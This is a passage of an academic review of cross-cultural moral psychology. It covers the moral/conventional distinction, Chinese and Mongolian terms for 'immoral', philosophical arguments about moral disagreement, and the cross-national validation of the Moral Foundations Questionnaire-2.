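The differences between groups did not shrink in the "no harm" columns, as they should have if beliefs about harm explained them. The groups of adults also did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm. In the groups that mostly moralized the offensive acts, whether an act bothered people predicted their verdict better than whether they thought it hurt anyone. Their verdict matched their answer about being bothered in 70% of cases and their answer about harm in 56%. In the mostly permissive groups, harm was the better predictor, matching the verdict in 66% of cases, compared with 55% for being bothered.

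Haidt and colleagues had predicted that both city and class would matter, but they were surprised by how much class mattered. Among adults, the class difference was larger than the difference between cities, and the Philadelphia students had more in common with students in Brazil than with their poorer neighbours. Psychologists who compare only students from different countries will therefore overestimate how much people agree. We can't tell from the study which aspect of class matters, because the students also had more schooling, and in Philadelphia the richer participants were all white and the poorer ones all black.

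The children differed by city as well as by class. Among the poorer children of Recife, 87% judged it universally wrong to ignore a uniform rule, and 80% said the same of eating with one's hands. Their answers about these conventions hardly differed from their answers about the swing, even though the interviewers had told every child during a warm-up that countries may have different customs. Pushing the boy off the swing was supposed to be the plainest case of a moral wrong, yet only half of the students in Recife judged it universally wrong.

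However, Haidt and colleagues did not follow Turiel's test exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they never asked what would happen if an authority allowed the act, and that they counted a wish to punish as a sign of moral judgment, although people punish breaches of convention too. Two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues, from 2016 and 2020, avoided both problems. They used similar offences, such as eating a pet dog or defecating in a Buddhist temple, asked whether anyone was harmed, and kept close to Turiel's questions. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless. This is probably the best evidence against the view that harm separates moral wrongs from breaches of convention, though it rests on two studies.

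Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) have a different explanation for the class difference. A person has to imagine a country that has agreed to allow pyjamas at work, and set aside their usual reaction, to see that wearing them there would be fine. In their experiment, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that such an act would still be wrong. They suggested that Haidt's poorer participants had the same values as the richer ones but found the hypothetical question harder. They did not compare social classes, so this is speculation, and it would be rash to attribute a whole community's moral views to poor reasoning.

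### Did people really see no victim?

People who say that nobody was hurt may not quite believe it. Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) tested whether people see "harmless" taboos as harmless. They argued that people see victims in them, and that this supports the dyadic theory of morality. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a short account of this research for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, mentions a Southern Baptist preacher who wrote to thank the researchers for recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful.

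Researchers can easily overlook harm that participants see in an act. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that Americans thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water before drinking it, even if the hosts allowed it. He concluded that disgust can make a rule of etiquette seem independent of authority. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment in 2009, they also asked whether the spitting affected anyone badly. About 71% said it did, usually thinking of the other guests, and these participants were more likely to say that the hosts' permission made no difference. Royzman (2011) reports that perceived harm was also a better predictor than negative feeling of whether people moralized incest between siblings.

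In Haidt's interviews, by contrast, the adults named a victim other than the offender in only 13% of cases. They mentioned some kind of harm in 38%, mostly guilt or illness that the offenders might bring on themselves. Haidt and colleagues suspected that some people condemned an act first and then looked for a victim. For example, one child who struggled to explain why it was wrong to clean a toilet with the flag said that it might block the drain.

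Supporters of Moral Foundations Theory, writing for the SPSP, complain that Gray's group can find harm everywhere only because it counts any personal, group, institutional or spiritual damage as harm. With a definition that broad, researchers would have to learn what a community thinks can be damaged before they could predict which acts it treats as moral wrongs and which as breaches of custom. This is much of what Shweder went to Bhubaneswar to find out.

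### When harm is far away or allowed

Both sides of this argument assume that people treat plain harm as a moral wrong in Turiel's sense. Kelly and colleagues doubted this. They noticed that researchers had tested almost only the kinds of harm that children do to one another, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers.

Kelly and colleagues recruited 1,635 adults online, about five-sixths of whom lived in the United States. Each participant read a pair of related cases and judged whether the act in each was all right and how bad it was on a scale from 0 to 9. In one pair, a ship's officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes, first on a ship three hundred years ago, when whipping was legal and almost everyone approved of it, and then on an American cargo ship in 2004. Other pairs compared slavery in ancient Greece and Rome with slavery in the American South, or varied whether the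 law allowed a teacher to spank a pupil. If people judge harmful acts to be wrong regardless of time and authority, their two answers in each pair should match. Kelly and colleagues report that this wider range of harmful acts did not produce the moral package.

The result started a long argument. Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, observes that two of the cases were ordinary schoolyard ones and gave similar results, so the difference between adult and childish wrongs cannot explain the result. In *On the Morality of Harm*, Stich, Fessler and Kelly tried to answer other criticisms from Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza. The whipping case is also weak because a participant could excuse the earlier officer for doing what nearly everyone around him thought proper and still think that whipping was wrong.

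Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, used acts that are harder to excuse. They read six stories to 52 people on the streets of Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles, including one about a man who steals a stranger's money and another about a man who beats his wife without provocation. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good), with 5 as neutral. They then rated it again, supposing that community leaders had called such acts "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened in a distant society.

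In Los Angeles the average rating rose from 1.98 to 2.43 when leaders approved, 2.31 when the act was long ago and 2.23 when it was far away. In Seoul it rose from 2.01 to 2.38, 2.64 and 2.61 in the same three cases. Researchers had earlier asked the same questions in seven societies, including Californian cities, a Ukrainian town and villages in Bolivia and Fiji. Distance softened people's judgments in all seven, and approval by authorities clearly softened them in four. Holbrook and colleagues call this *moral parochialism*. They argue that it arises because accusers always risk retaliation, but gain a reputation or deter future offenders mainly at home.

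They also doubt that people were simply imagining excuses for the distant offender. Participants in Seoul blamed the situation far more than those in Los Angeles did (an average of 7.06 versus 3.40 on a nine-point scale), yet they judged the original acts just as wrong.

This shows that Turiel's criteria, independence from place and authority, are matters of degree, even for theft and wife-beating. It does not show that people regard these acts as conventions, because every average stayed far on the bad side of neutral. Someone who moved from 2 to 2.6 would presumably still answer "yes" if Turiel asked whether the act was wrong. But a researcher who sorts wrongs by these criteria has to decide how much softening still counts as "independent", and a different cut-off could change how some acts are classified. *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* (Sackris) goes further, arguing that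 moral judgment may not be a distinctive kind of judgment.

### Asking people what they call moral

A researcher can avoid the whole quarrel over criteria by asking people directly which of their judgments are moral. Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, did this with what they call the Moral Questionnaire. It presents a series of norms, such as the belief of many people in Vanuatu that men should wear colourful shirts on public holidays, and asks two questions about each:

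1. Should people in your own country follow this norm? (from −3, strongly disagree, to 3, strongly agree)
2. Is the judgment you just made a moral judgment or some other kind? (from −3, clearly not moral, to 3, clearly moral)

The first question only prompts people to make a judgment. Someone who rejects cutting off thieves' hands can call that rejection a moral judgment, so the second answer shows what they count as a moral matter, not whether they approve of the practice.

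Levine and colleagues then grouped the norms by *hierarchical clustering*. For any two norms i and j, they squared the difference between each participant's answers to the second question and added up the squares: d(i, j) = Σ(xᵢ − xⱼ)². Two norms are close if the same people tend to call both of them moral. The procedure starts with every norm in its own group, joins the two closest groups, and repeats until one group is left. The distance between two groups is the average distance between their members. A sudden jump in distance means that step joined norms that people treat very differently, so the researchers used the groups from just before the jump. They labeled the group with the highest average rating "moral" rather than deciding beforehand which norms were moral.

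The researchers first checked the method by trying 20 norms on 690 philosophers and on 199 other US residents, who were mostly liberal and not very religious. In both samples, the norms split into one group about unjustified harm and limits on freedom and another about prudence, authority and ways of life. On average, participants rated the first group as moral and the second as not moral. Another 143 Americans imagined people violating or enforcing 16 of these norms, and they rated offences in the moral group higher on all ten measures, including harm, guilt, disgust and deserved punishment. The check shows that the method can detect a distinction based on harm in people whom psychologists already expected to make it, but not that it would work as well for people who draw the distinction elsewhere.

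For the main study, two informants from each of four religions listed norms their communities follow, and the researchers randomly picked ten norms from each religion. They added five norms they expected participants to judge as moral, such as not killing for no reason, and five they did not expect participants to judge as moral, such as not eating pasta with one's fingers. About 50 people in each of five groups judged all 50 norms.

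The secular participants had a small moral group of eight norms, all concerned with harm, justice or rights. The Jewish participants' moral group contained the same eight, and seven of the ten Jewish norms formed their own group on the non-moral side. The Mormons' moral group contained the same eight plus seven Mormon norms, which formed a separate branch within it. The Muslims' moral group contained seven of the eight, with nine of the ten Muslim norms mixed in among them. The Hindu participants' answers produced no clear division. A second study with new samples replicated the main findings.

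Neither of the leading theories predicts this. If Turiel were right about everyone, the Mormons and Muslims should have left norms unrelated to harm or justice out of the moral domain. Moral Foundations Theory predicts that religion widens the moral domain, but it did not for the Jewish participants. Levine and colleagues found that politics and strength of religious commitment couldn't explain the pattern either. For example, the Jewish and Muslim participants did not differ significantly in their politics, but their moral domains were very different. The researchers tentatively suggest that members of religions that seek converts may moralize their religion's rules more because they want outsiders to adopt them.

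The choice of norms may affect the results as much as the religion does. The Muslim list included praying five times a day and eating only halal meat, which are central duties. The Jewish list had nothing about the Sabbath or kosher food, but did include having at least two children and not discussing vulgar topics around a rabbi. A different set of ten norms might have produced a different result. Still, an earlier study by Nucci and Turiel fits the Jewish result quite well. Orthodox Jewish children in the United States said that no authority could cancel certain religious rules, but that these rules did not bind everyone. Such rules are neither moral nor conventional by Turiel's criteria, so a test with only those two categories cannot classify them.

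Samples of about 50 people cannot represent a religion, especially one as varied as Hinduism. Cluster analysis includes no test of statistical significance, and it describes groups rather than individuals. If each Hindu participant drew a sharp line between moral and other norms, but in a different place, the combined answers would look as blurred as if nobody had drawn one. People in every group were also more likely to call a judgment moral when they felt strongly about the norm, so the clusters partly reflect strength of feeling.

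The question also depends on the English word "moral". More than 90% of the Jewish, Mormon and secular participants were native English speakers, compared with 66% of the Muslims and 36% of the Hindus. Levine and colleagues concede that the Hindu participants may draw a similar distinction with another word. This is plausible because the usual translations of "immoral" into Chinese and Mongolian do not seem to cover the same acts as the English word.

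## Does "immoral" mean the same in every language?

Asking Chinese people which acts are immoral requires a Chinese word for "immoral". Dictionaries give *bu daode*, from *bu* ("not"), *dao* ("way" or "path") and *de* (often rendered as "virtue"). In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) checked this translation with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 asked to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode* and one wrote a variant of it. The other 31 chose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all picked *bu daode*. Yet the acts that Chinese speakers call *bu daode* are very different from those that English speakers call "immoral".

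### Spitting and killing

In their first study, Buchtel and colleagues had 609 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" The researchers sorted the 1,259 answers into 46 categories. Students in Vancouver and Melbourne most often mentioned stealing, then harming others. In Shanghai the most common answers were littering and spitting in the street. Beijing students most often mentioned neglect of parents, breaches of law or public order, betrayal and adultery. Killing was among the ten most common answers in both Western cities but came up only once in more than 600 answers from Shanghai and Beijing. Category frequencies correlated at 0.89 between Vancouver and Melbourne, and at 0.07 to 0.26 between Western and mainland Chinese cities.

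For the second study, the researchers chose 26 of the acts that students had mentioned and asked 480 new students to label each one "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". The table gives the percentage who chose "immoral" for ten of the acts. "Western" means Canadian and Australian.

| Act | Western | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting in the street | 11 | 42 | 70 |
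| Talking and laughing loudly in public | 2 | 14 | 60 |
| Disrespect to one's parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Casual sex with many people | 17 | 76 | 64 |
| Invading privacy, e.g. reading a diary | 63 | 81 | 83 |
| Cheating on a spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Corruption and bribery | 84 | 87 | 66 |
| Stealing | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |
| Breaking the law | 27 | 38 | 15 |

The Beijing students did not condone killing. The 58% who withheld the label "immoral" called it "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word".

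Buchtel and colleagues tested whether Chinese students call spitting immoral because they think it harms society as a whole. They asked 443 Americans and mainland Chinese to label the same acts and then rate how harmful and how uncivilized each one was. In the United States, the share of people who called an act immoral correlated at 0.92 with its average harm rating and at 0.75 with its average incivility rating. In China, the correlations were 0.27 for harm and 0.83 for incivility. The two groups largely agreed about which acts are harmful (their ratings correlated at 0.80), so the Chinese participants did not think killing was only mildly harmful or spitting was very harmful.

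However, the two groups' ratings of how uncivilized the acts were barely correlated (0.14). Americans' ratings of incivility correlated strongly with their ratings of harm (0.80), but for the Chinese this correlation was only 0.15. Americans may take "uncivilized" to mean "barbaric", which describes murder better than spitting. The word meant to explain the difference between the groups therefore has its own translation problem, and it is safe to say that the Chinese equate immorality with incivility only if "incivility" has its Chinese sense.

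### Is it the wrong word?

In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) looked for a better translation. They asked people in the United States, Lithuania and mainland China to list either at least five immoral acts or at least five uncultured ones (*bu wenming* in Chinese). Among the Americans, 82% listed killing as immoral and 78% listed stealing. Among the Chinese, 49% listed being loud, 47% littering and 42% spitting, and one person listed killing.

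In the Chinese lists, seven of the ten most common *bu daode* acts were also among the ten most common *bu wenming* acts. The two Lithuanian top tens shared three acts, and the two English ones shared only stealing. The Lithuanians also listed spitting, littering and noise, but as uncultured rather than immoral.

Dranseika and colleagues then tried two other Chinese words. *Lunli*, a term for ethics, originally referred to the order of human relations. People asked for acts that were *bu lunli* mostly listed insults, fights, spitting, adultery and neglect of parents. The list for *bu hefa*, "illegal", was most like the American one, with stealing (88%), rape (40%) and killing (33%) at the top. But Americans would probably also name theft and murder if asked for illegal acts, so the similarity doesn't show that *bu hefa* means "immoral". Dranseika and colleagues conclude that none of these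 words is an adequate translation.

The Hong Kong students' answers in Buchtel's second study are further evidence that a simple mistake in translation doesn't explain the differences between Chinese and Western answers. These students answered the same Chinese question as the Beijing students, but their answers were different. Among them, 75% called killing immoral and 42% called spitting immoral. Across all 26 acts, the percentage calling an act immoral differed by an average of 15 points between Hong Kong and Beijing students, 14 between Hong Kong students and Westerners, and 26 between Beijing students and Westerners. In the first study, the Hong Kong answers were more like those from Vancouver and Melbourne than those from the mainland. Buchtel and colleagues infer that people's ideas of morality, and not just the choice of word, affected their answers.

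The inference is reasonable but not certain. Students in Hong Kong grow up with both Chinese and Western traditions, and many of them may use *bu daode* as the equivalent of the English word "immoral". The word would then have two meanings. More of the Hong Kong students also called casual sex immoral than in either of the other groups, so they were not simply halfway between the two.

Mongolian had no term specifically for "morality" before the Soviet period, according to Berniūnas (2019) in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*. To translate the word, Mongolians then joined *yos*, which means rule, custom or etiquette, to *surtakhuun*, "those things that have been taught". *Indefinable, relative omnipresence* (2016), an article on traditional Mongolian culture, describes *yos* as a vision of world order that people use to judge conduct more than they use ideas of good and evil.

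Berniūnas asked 49 people, mostly students, to list acts contrary to *yos surtakhuun*. A third mentioned disrespect. Lying and being a burden to others came next, at 16% each, and two people mentioned killing. The lists are weak evidence because they averaged only three items and came at the end of a longer questionnaire. But they suggest that the new term took on the associations of the old word *yos* rather than those of "morality". Hindi may be similar. Buchtel and colleagues cite Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011), who suggest in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* that the closest Hindi word for "morality" is more like "social norms".

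### Everyday life, the law and character

Salience does not seem to explain why students in Shanghai and Vancouver gave different examples. People asked for examples tend to give whatever comes to mind, but students in both cities see litter every day and almost never see a murder. Students in Vancouver still mentioned killing. Salience also cannot explain the labels in the second study, because every participant had to judge killing.

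What people think morality is for may affect what comes to mind. Dranseika and colleagues quote the philosopher Joel Kupperman, who complained that English-speaking philosophers practise "big moment ethics", which concentrates on rare, momentous choices and leaves people free to do as they like the rest of the time. Confucian writers, by contrast, put great weight on *li*, the ritual and courtesy that should govern ordinary dealings with others. *Well-Functioning Daos and Moral Relativism* observes that the Confucians seem unable to separate moral actions from social, religious or aesthetic ones.

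Few Beijing students called killing immoral, possibly because they saw it as a legal matter instead. Buchtel and colleagues point out that Chinese tradition left serious crime to the law and looked for virtue in small daily actions, so murder might be too extreme to count as *bu daode*. Consistent with this, only 15% of the Beijing students called breaking the law immoral. But this can only be part of the explanation, because 66% of the same students called corruption immoral and 56% called theft immoral, and both are crimes.

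The wording of the options may also have exaggerated the difference. A student could believe that killing is *bu daode* and still find the word too weak, just as an English speaker would hesitate to call a massacre "improper". This student would probably choose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word". The 42% for killing may therefore understate how many people think it is *bu daode*. The figure for spitting is more reliable, since 70% of the Beijing students chose the label.

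The two words may also express different concepts. Buchtel (2023), in a short commentary titled *Moral disciplining provides a satisfying explanation for Chinese lay concepts of immorality*, describes *bu daode* conduct as showing a coarse character. Buchtel discusses studies in which people said how they would explain to a child why various acts are wrong. Americans repeatedly cited harm, and even said that disgusting acts were wrong because people harm themselves by doing them. Chinese participants cited disrespect, impoliteness and lack of sympathy. In Hong Kong, the most common objection even to harmful acts was that they were disrespectful.

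These answers are hard to reconcile with the view that all moral norms reduce to harm. Buchtel remarks that the Chinese participants could equally argue that all moral norms reduce to respect and character. The different-concept explanation accounts for more of the data than the others because it explains both why people apply *bu daode* to spitting and why they give the reasons they do. It less clearly explains the low figure for killing, since a murderer presumably has a bad character too.

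### Judging without the word

People can have a concept without having a single word for it, so some researchers have avoided the word. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) gave 566 students in Shenyang, in north-eastern China, short stories about things people do. They asked whether the act was wrong and, following Turiel, whether it would still be wrong if the student's own society accepted it, or in a country where everyone did. They described students who answered yes each time as having a strong normative conviction.

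| Act | Strong conviction (%) |
|---|---|
| Teasing a disabled person | 95 |
| Running over a squirrel on purpose | 91 |
| Spitting at a bus stop | 87 |
| Copying answers in an exam | 72 |
| Not visiting one's parents | 68 |
| Cursing in a restaurant full of children | 67 |
| Talking loudly on a bus | 48 |
| Wearing revealing clothes | 5 |
| Not having children | 4 |

Turiel would have predicted the answers about teasing and cheating, but not those about spitting. Visiting one's parents and having children both belong to *xiao*, the traditional duty of family reverence, yet the students were firm about one and indifferent to the other. So even a strong Confucian influence doesn't make every traditional norm universal. No Americans took part, so we can't tell from these figures how far the two countries differ.

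The students also rated six possible reasons why each act was wrong. Across all the stories, how uncultured they thought an act was predicted their convictions best (regression coefficient 0.51), followed by how much suffering they thought it caused (0.31). But this may be because "uncultured" is such a broad term of criticism in Chinese. On a seven-point scale, students rated teasing a disabled person higher for being uncultured (6.47) than for causing suffering (5.96), whereas few English speakers would treat such cruelty mainly as a lapse of culture.

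In Mongolia too, the examples that people associate with a moral term are a poor guide to which acts they think are wrong everywhere. Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016), in *Are there different moral domains?*, put similar questions to 266 students there. In a story about hitting, 34 of 43 students said the act would be wrong even if a trusted authority or a whole country thought otherwise. Yet few people mentioned violence when Berniūnas asked for acts contrary to *yos surtakhuun*.

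### Disagreeing or talking past each other

If a student from Vancouver says that killing is immoral, and a student from Beijing replies that *bu daode* is not the right word for it, they may be disagreeing about morality, or the two words may just mean different things.

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives their word for "good". The missionary uses the word for people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals use it for people who are bold and collect many scalps. If the word only described people, the two sides would be talking about different qualities and could not contradict each other. Hare thought that they do disagree, because both use the word to commend people. On this view, a word translates as "good" because speakers use it to commend, even if they apply it to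 different kinds of people.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar case in the early 1990s against some moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts. These realists thought a moral word refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of it, much as "water" refers to H₂O. Hilary Putnam had earlier imagined a Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks like water but is chemically different. When people there say "water", they mean their own liquid, so they are not disagreeing with us about ours.

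Horgan and Timmons described a *Moral Twin Earth*, whose inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" to decide what to do and to judge one another, as we do. In their example, our use of these words follows the consequences of actions, while theirs follows duties that hold whatever the consequences. According to the realists' theory, "right" then means different things on the two planets, so people on one planet cannot contradict people on the other when they call an action right. Horgan and Timmons find it far more natural to say that the two populations disagree about what is right. They conclude that moral words do not get their meaning the way "water" does.

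Both arguments assume that the two words have the same role. Hare's missionary has learned the cannibals' most general word of praise, but *bu daode* is not the most general Chinese word of blame. The Beijing students could also call an act "wrong", and those who did not call killing immoral called it wrong. The two students in the example therefore agree that the act is wrong and disagree only about which wrongs count as immoral, so a good interpreter could probably settle their argument. Much the same is true of spitting, which Westerners most often called "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word".

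A better translation would not remove the disagreement over loud talk in public and casual sex. The most common Western answer was that they are "not wrong at all", while 60% of the Beijing students called loud talk immoral and 64% called casual sex immoral. The two sides would still disagree if they stopped using the disputed word and argued only about whether people should behave in these ways. Some disagreement may remain even about spitting. Most of the Shenyang students thought it wrong even in a country where everyone accepts it, and a Canadian who objects to spitting only where it offends people would disagree with them.

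Whether *bu daode* and "immoral" have the same role is partly an empirical question. Buchtel and colleagues mention a study by Skitka and others that offers some evidence that they do. With "moral" translated as *daode*, people's sense of moral conviction predicted support for shunning others in a similar way in China and the United States. But Buchtel and colleagues add that it would be strange if people in China shunned a murderer less than someone who spits in the street. Nobody in their own three studies answered questions about shunning.

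The philosopher Janice Dowell objects to the Moral Twin Earth argument on the grounds that our intuitions about an imaginary language are poor evidence of what its words mean, because we are not competent speakers of it. Chinese does have competent speakers, and almost all the bilingual students in Hong Kong translated "immoral" as *bu daode*. This is evidence that the two terms share a meaning, although the students may only have been repeating what they learned in English lessons.

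### Is morality a historical invention?

Edouard Machery draws a more radical conclusion from such evidence. In "Morality: A Historical Invention", a chapter in the *Atlas of Moral Psychology* (2018), he argues that the distinction between moral and other norms is a product of particular historical circumstances rather than of evolution. He claims that many societies have had norms without setting some of them apart as moral, not that norms themselves, or the objection to murder, had to be invented.

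Machery and Mallon (2010), in *Evolution of Morality*, had already distinguished three claims. The first is that some components of moral psychology, such as particular emotions, evolved. The second is that the general capacity to hold norms evolved. They found both claims fairly well supported but thought they had little philosophical importance. The third and strongest claim is that a special capacity for *moral* norms evolved, and they found no adequate evidence for it.

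One of Machery's arguments draws on the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who holds that words for "ought", "good" and "bad" exist across languages, but that some languages have no word for "morality". Machery says that if the moral domain were a basic feature of human thought, every language should also have a word that distinguishes moral norms from other norms. The results from China and Mongolia strengthen this argument, since they suggest that even established translations of "moral" may not make that distinction.

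Machery admits that the historical circumstances are poorly understood. Berniūnas mentions one possibility, from Elizabeth Anscombe's 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy". Anscombe thought that Christianity had taught Europeans to see moral obligation as obedience to divine law, and that they kept this idea after many had stopped believing in God. This might explain why the American list of immoral acts so closely resembles a criminal code, but free lists from 60 Americans can't establish a claim about medieval history.

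A defender of a universal moral domain can reply that people often make distinctions they have no words for. Children treat nouns and verbs differently long before they learn what a noun is. In 2003, Yau and Smetana found that preschoolers in Hong Kong distinguished moral from conventional rules. The Shenyang students also separated acts that are wrong everywhere from acts that are nobody else's business. But they put spitting with the universal wrongs, so the reply supports a distinction between universal and local norms better than it supports Turiel's view of which acts belong on each side.

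Another reply is that the two words may serve the same function. Fitouchi and colleagues, to whom Buchtel's commentary responded, argue that people moralize self-discipline because it helps them cooperate. If they are right, *bu daode* and "immoral" may both have developed to regulate cooperation, even though the first is more about coarse behaviour and the second more about harm. But laws against murder also protect cooperation. Buchtel and colleagues had already noted in 2015 that if Chinese society relies on law rather than morality to deal with murder, promoting cooperation can't be what makes a norm moral.

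English speakers may not have a unified moral domain either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sinnott-Armstrong doubts whether moral judgments have any unifying feature. If he is right, it would be a mistake to use the English word as a fixed standard for matching foreign terms. Berniūnas recommends naming the specific capacity, such as "an evolved sense of fairness" rather than an evolved sense of morality. Researchers could then find out whether people in Ulaanbaatar and Vancouver share a sense of fairness without first settling whether both groups regard fairness as a moral matter.

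## Do moral concerns cluster in the same way everywhere?

Communities that agree about which wrongs are moral may still group them differently. Most of the cross-cultural evidence on this comes from questionnaires about moral concerns. Researchers analyse the answers to see which concerns tend to be strong in the same people.

### How answers become groups

Suppose a thousand people rate how well three statements describe them. The first is about valuing compassion, the second about comforting people in trouble, and the third about admiring those who stay virgins until marriage. If people who rate the first statement highly usually rate the second highly too, whatever they think of virginity, the first two probably reflect one concern and the third another. *Factor analysis* extends this reasoning to dozens of statements at once. It looks for a few unobserved variables, or factors, that would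 explain the correlations among all the answers. For a statement that reflects a single factor, the model is

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a person's answer and η is the strength of that person's concern. The *loading* λ is how much the answer rises when the concern rises by one unit. The *intercept* τ is the expected answer when the concern is zero, and ε covers everything else that affects the answer.

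Researchers can let the computer estimate how strongly each statement loads on each factor, or specify the groups in advance and check how well the model reproduces the data. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, list the usual standards for how well a model fits. The comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 at best, should be above 0.95 for a good fit and above 0.90 for an acceptable one. The root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is 0 at best, should be below 0.06 or 0.08.

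Factor analysis groups moral concerns by how people's scores on them correlate. Care and equality will share a factor if the same people score high on both, even if those people consider cruelty and inequality entirely different kinds of wrong. Factor analysis is therefore only indirect evidence about how people sort wrongs into kinds.

### When scores can be compared

To compare countries, researchers also need *measurement invariance*, which has several levels. The same statements must belong to the same factors in each country (configural invariance), with the same loadings (metric invariance) and the same intercepts (scalar invariance). If the loadings differ, the same difference in concern changes the answers more in one country than in another. If the intercepts differ, people in different countries with the same level of concern give different answers.

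For example, a purity scale might have three statements, about chastity, foul language and treating the body as a temple. People in countries A and B care equally about purity and would rate each statement 3 out of 5 on average. But in country B the temple statement echoes a familiar sermon, so everyone there rates it 1.2 points higher. Country A's average is 3.0 and country B's is (3 + 3 + 4.2) / 3 = 3.4. A researcher comparing these averages would wrongly report that people in B care more about purity. The correlations would not reveal the mistake, because adding the same amount to everyone's answer leaves them unchanged, so both countries would have the same factor with the same loadings.

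### Rebuilding the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The original questionnaire had 30 items and five scales. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review, reports that the questionnaire's five-factor model failed to converge in a study of 27 countries, so the software could not find a stable solution. Another team found the five factors stable, but it had grouped its countries into only two blocs, WEIRD and non-WEIRD. In a comparison of Iran with the United States, the questionnaire failed at all three levels of invariance, which test whether it measures the same things in the same way in both countries.

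*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes several causes. Outside the West, the care and fairness items in particular had low internal consistency. Half the items asked how "relevant" a consideration was to the participant's judgments, a format that made the scales less consistent. One purity item mentioned God, so it partly measured whether people were religious. Translators struggled to put an item about "unnatural" acts into Persian.

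For the MFQ-2, Atari and his co-authors wrote 116 new statements and tested them in the United States and India. They dropped the weaker ones, tested 90 in those two countries and Iran, and then 71 in the United States, Ecuador and China. They gave the remaining 50 to 3,902 people in 19 further countries, from Argentina and Japan to Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, with about 205 in each. They used these answers to choose the final 36 statements. The samples roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and political orientation, but everyone had enough schooling and internet access to complete an online survey, and nobody came from a small-scale society.

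Six factors fitted the pooled data from all participants very well (CFI 0.979, RMSEA 0.024). When the researchers required the same structure in every country, the CFI fell to 0.896, just below the usual minimum, although the RMSEA of 0.052 was still good. The six factors also result partly from how the researchers selected the statements, because they kept the ones that fitted those factors.

Some of the factors are narrower than their names suggest. The three loyalty statements about one's country load at 0.70 or more on the loyalty factor, while the other three, about teams and communities, load at 0.37 or less. The purity factor is mostly about sex. The two statements that load highest on it praise chastity and virginity (0.84 and 0.79), while those about the body as a temple, natural medicines and foul language all load below 0.30. A Brahman family that is strict about fish, haircuts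 and death could hardly express these concerns on the MFQ-2.

### Which concerns vary most?

Exact scalar invariance is almost impossible to achieve in 19 countries at once, so Atari and colleagues used a more lenient method called *alignment*. It lets loadings and intercepts differ, and looks for a solution in which most of them are nearly equal and a few differ a lot. The scores count as comparable if no more than 25% of these values differ. Loadings caused almost no trouble, but the percentage of deviant intercepts ranged widely:

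| Foundation | Deviant intercepts (%) | Lowest national mean | Highest national mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3 | 3.03 (Japan) | 4.38 (Egypt) |
| Proportionality | 11.4 | 3.14 (Japan) | 4.37 (Egypt) |
| Authority | 16.7 | 2.67 (Japan) | 4.21 (Nigeria) |
| Equality | 21.9 | 2.27 (Japan) | 3.56 (Egypt) |
| Loyalty | 24.6 | 2.66 (Japan) | 4.42 (Egypt) |
| Purity | 39.5 | 2.51 (Ireland) | 4.19 (Egypt) |

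Purity failed the test and loyalty barely passed. The statement about the body as a temple did worst, with an intercept that deviated in 10 of the 19 countries, much as in the imaginary example.

Purity is also the foundation most closely tied to culture. The researchers had an index of cultural distance from the United States for 14 of the 19 countries. More distant countries tended to score higher on every foundation, but the correlation was 0.43 for purity, 0.25 for loyalty and no more than 0.18 for the others. So purity seems to vary most, but it is also the foundation on which the questionnaire's comparisons are least reliable. The gap of 1.68 points between Ireland and Egypt is probably too large for intercepts alone to explain, since nearly every statement would have to be biased in the same direction. But a gap of 0.2, such as the one between Mexico and Belgium, could easily be an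 artefact.

In the table, Japan has the lowest mean on five scales and Egypt the highest on five. Egyptians may care more about moral concerns in general, or people in some countries may be readier to say that a statement describes them extremely well. If the second explanation is right, each country's ranking of its own concerns is more informative than its raw scores. In Japan, purity scored higher than equality and about the same as loyalty and authority, although Japan's raw purity score was among the lower ones across countries.

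### Two larger groups, or one?

Atari and colleagues tested Moral Foundations Theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations by treating each foundation as a point in a network. They linked two foundations if scores on them were correlated after controlling for the other four, then used an algorithm to find clusters of closely linked foundations.

The division appeared clearly in the United States. Among 262,629 visitors to a research website who had taken the old questionnaire, care and fairness formed one cluster and the other three foundations formed another. The MFQ-2 gave a similar result with 515 Americans, with care and equality in one cluster and proportionality joining the binding foundations in the other. But in 16 of the 19 other countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand had the American pattern. Peru also had two clusters,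 but equality clustered with purity.

This is good evidence that researchers cannot assume the American division holds elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the other 16 countries have no division at all, because samples of about 205 people may be too small to reveal one, and a general tendency to agree with statements would also push all six scores together.

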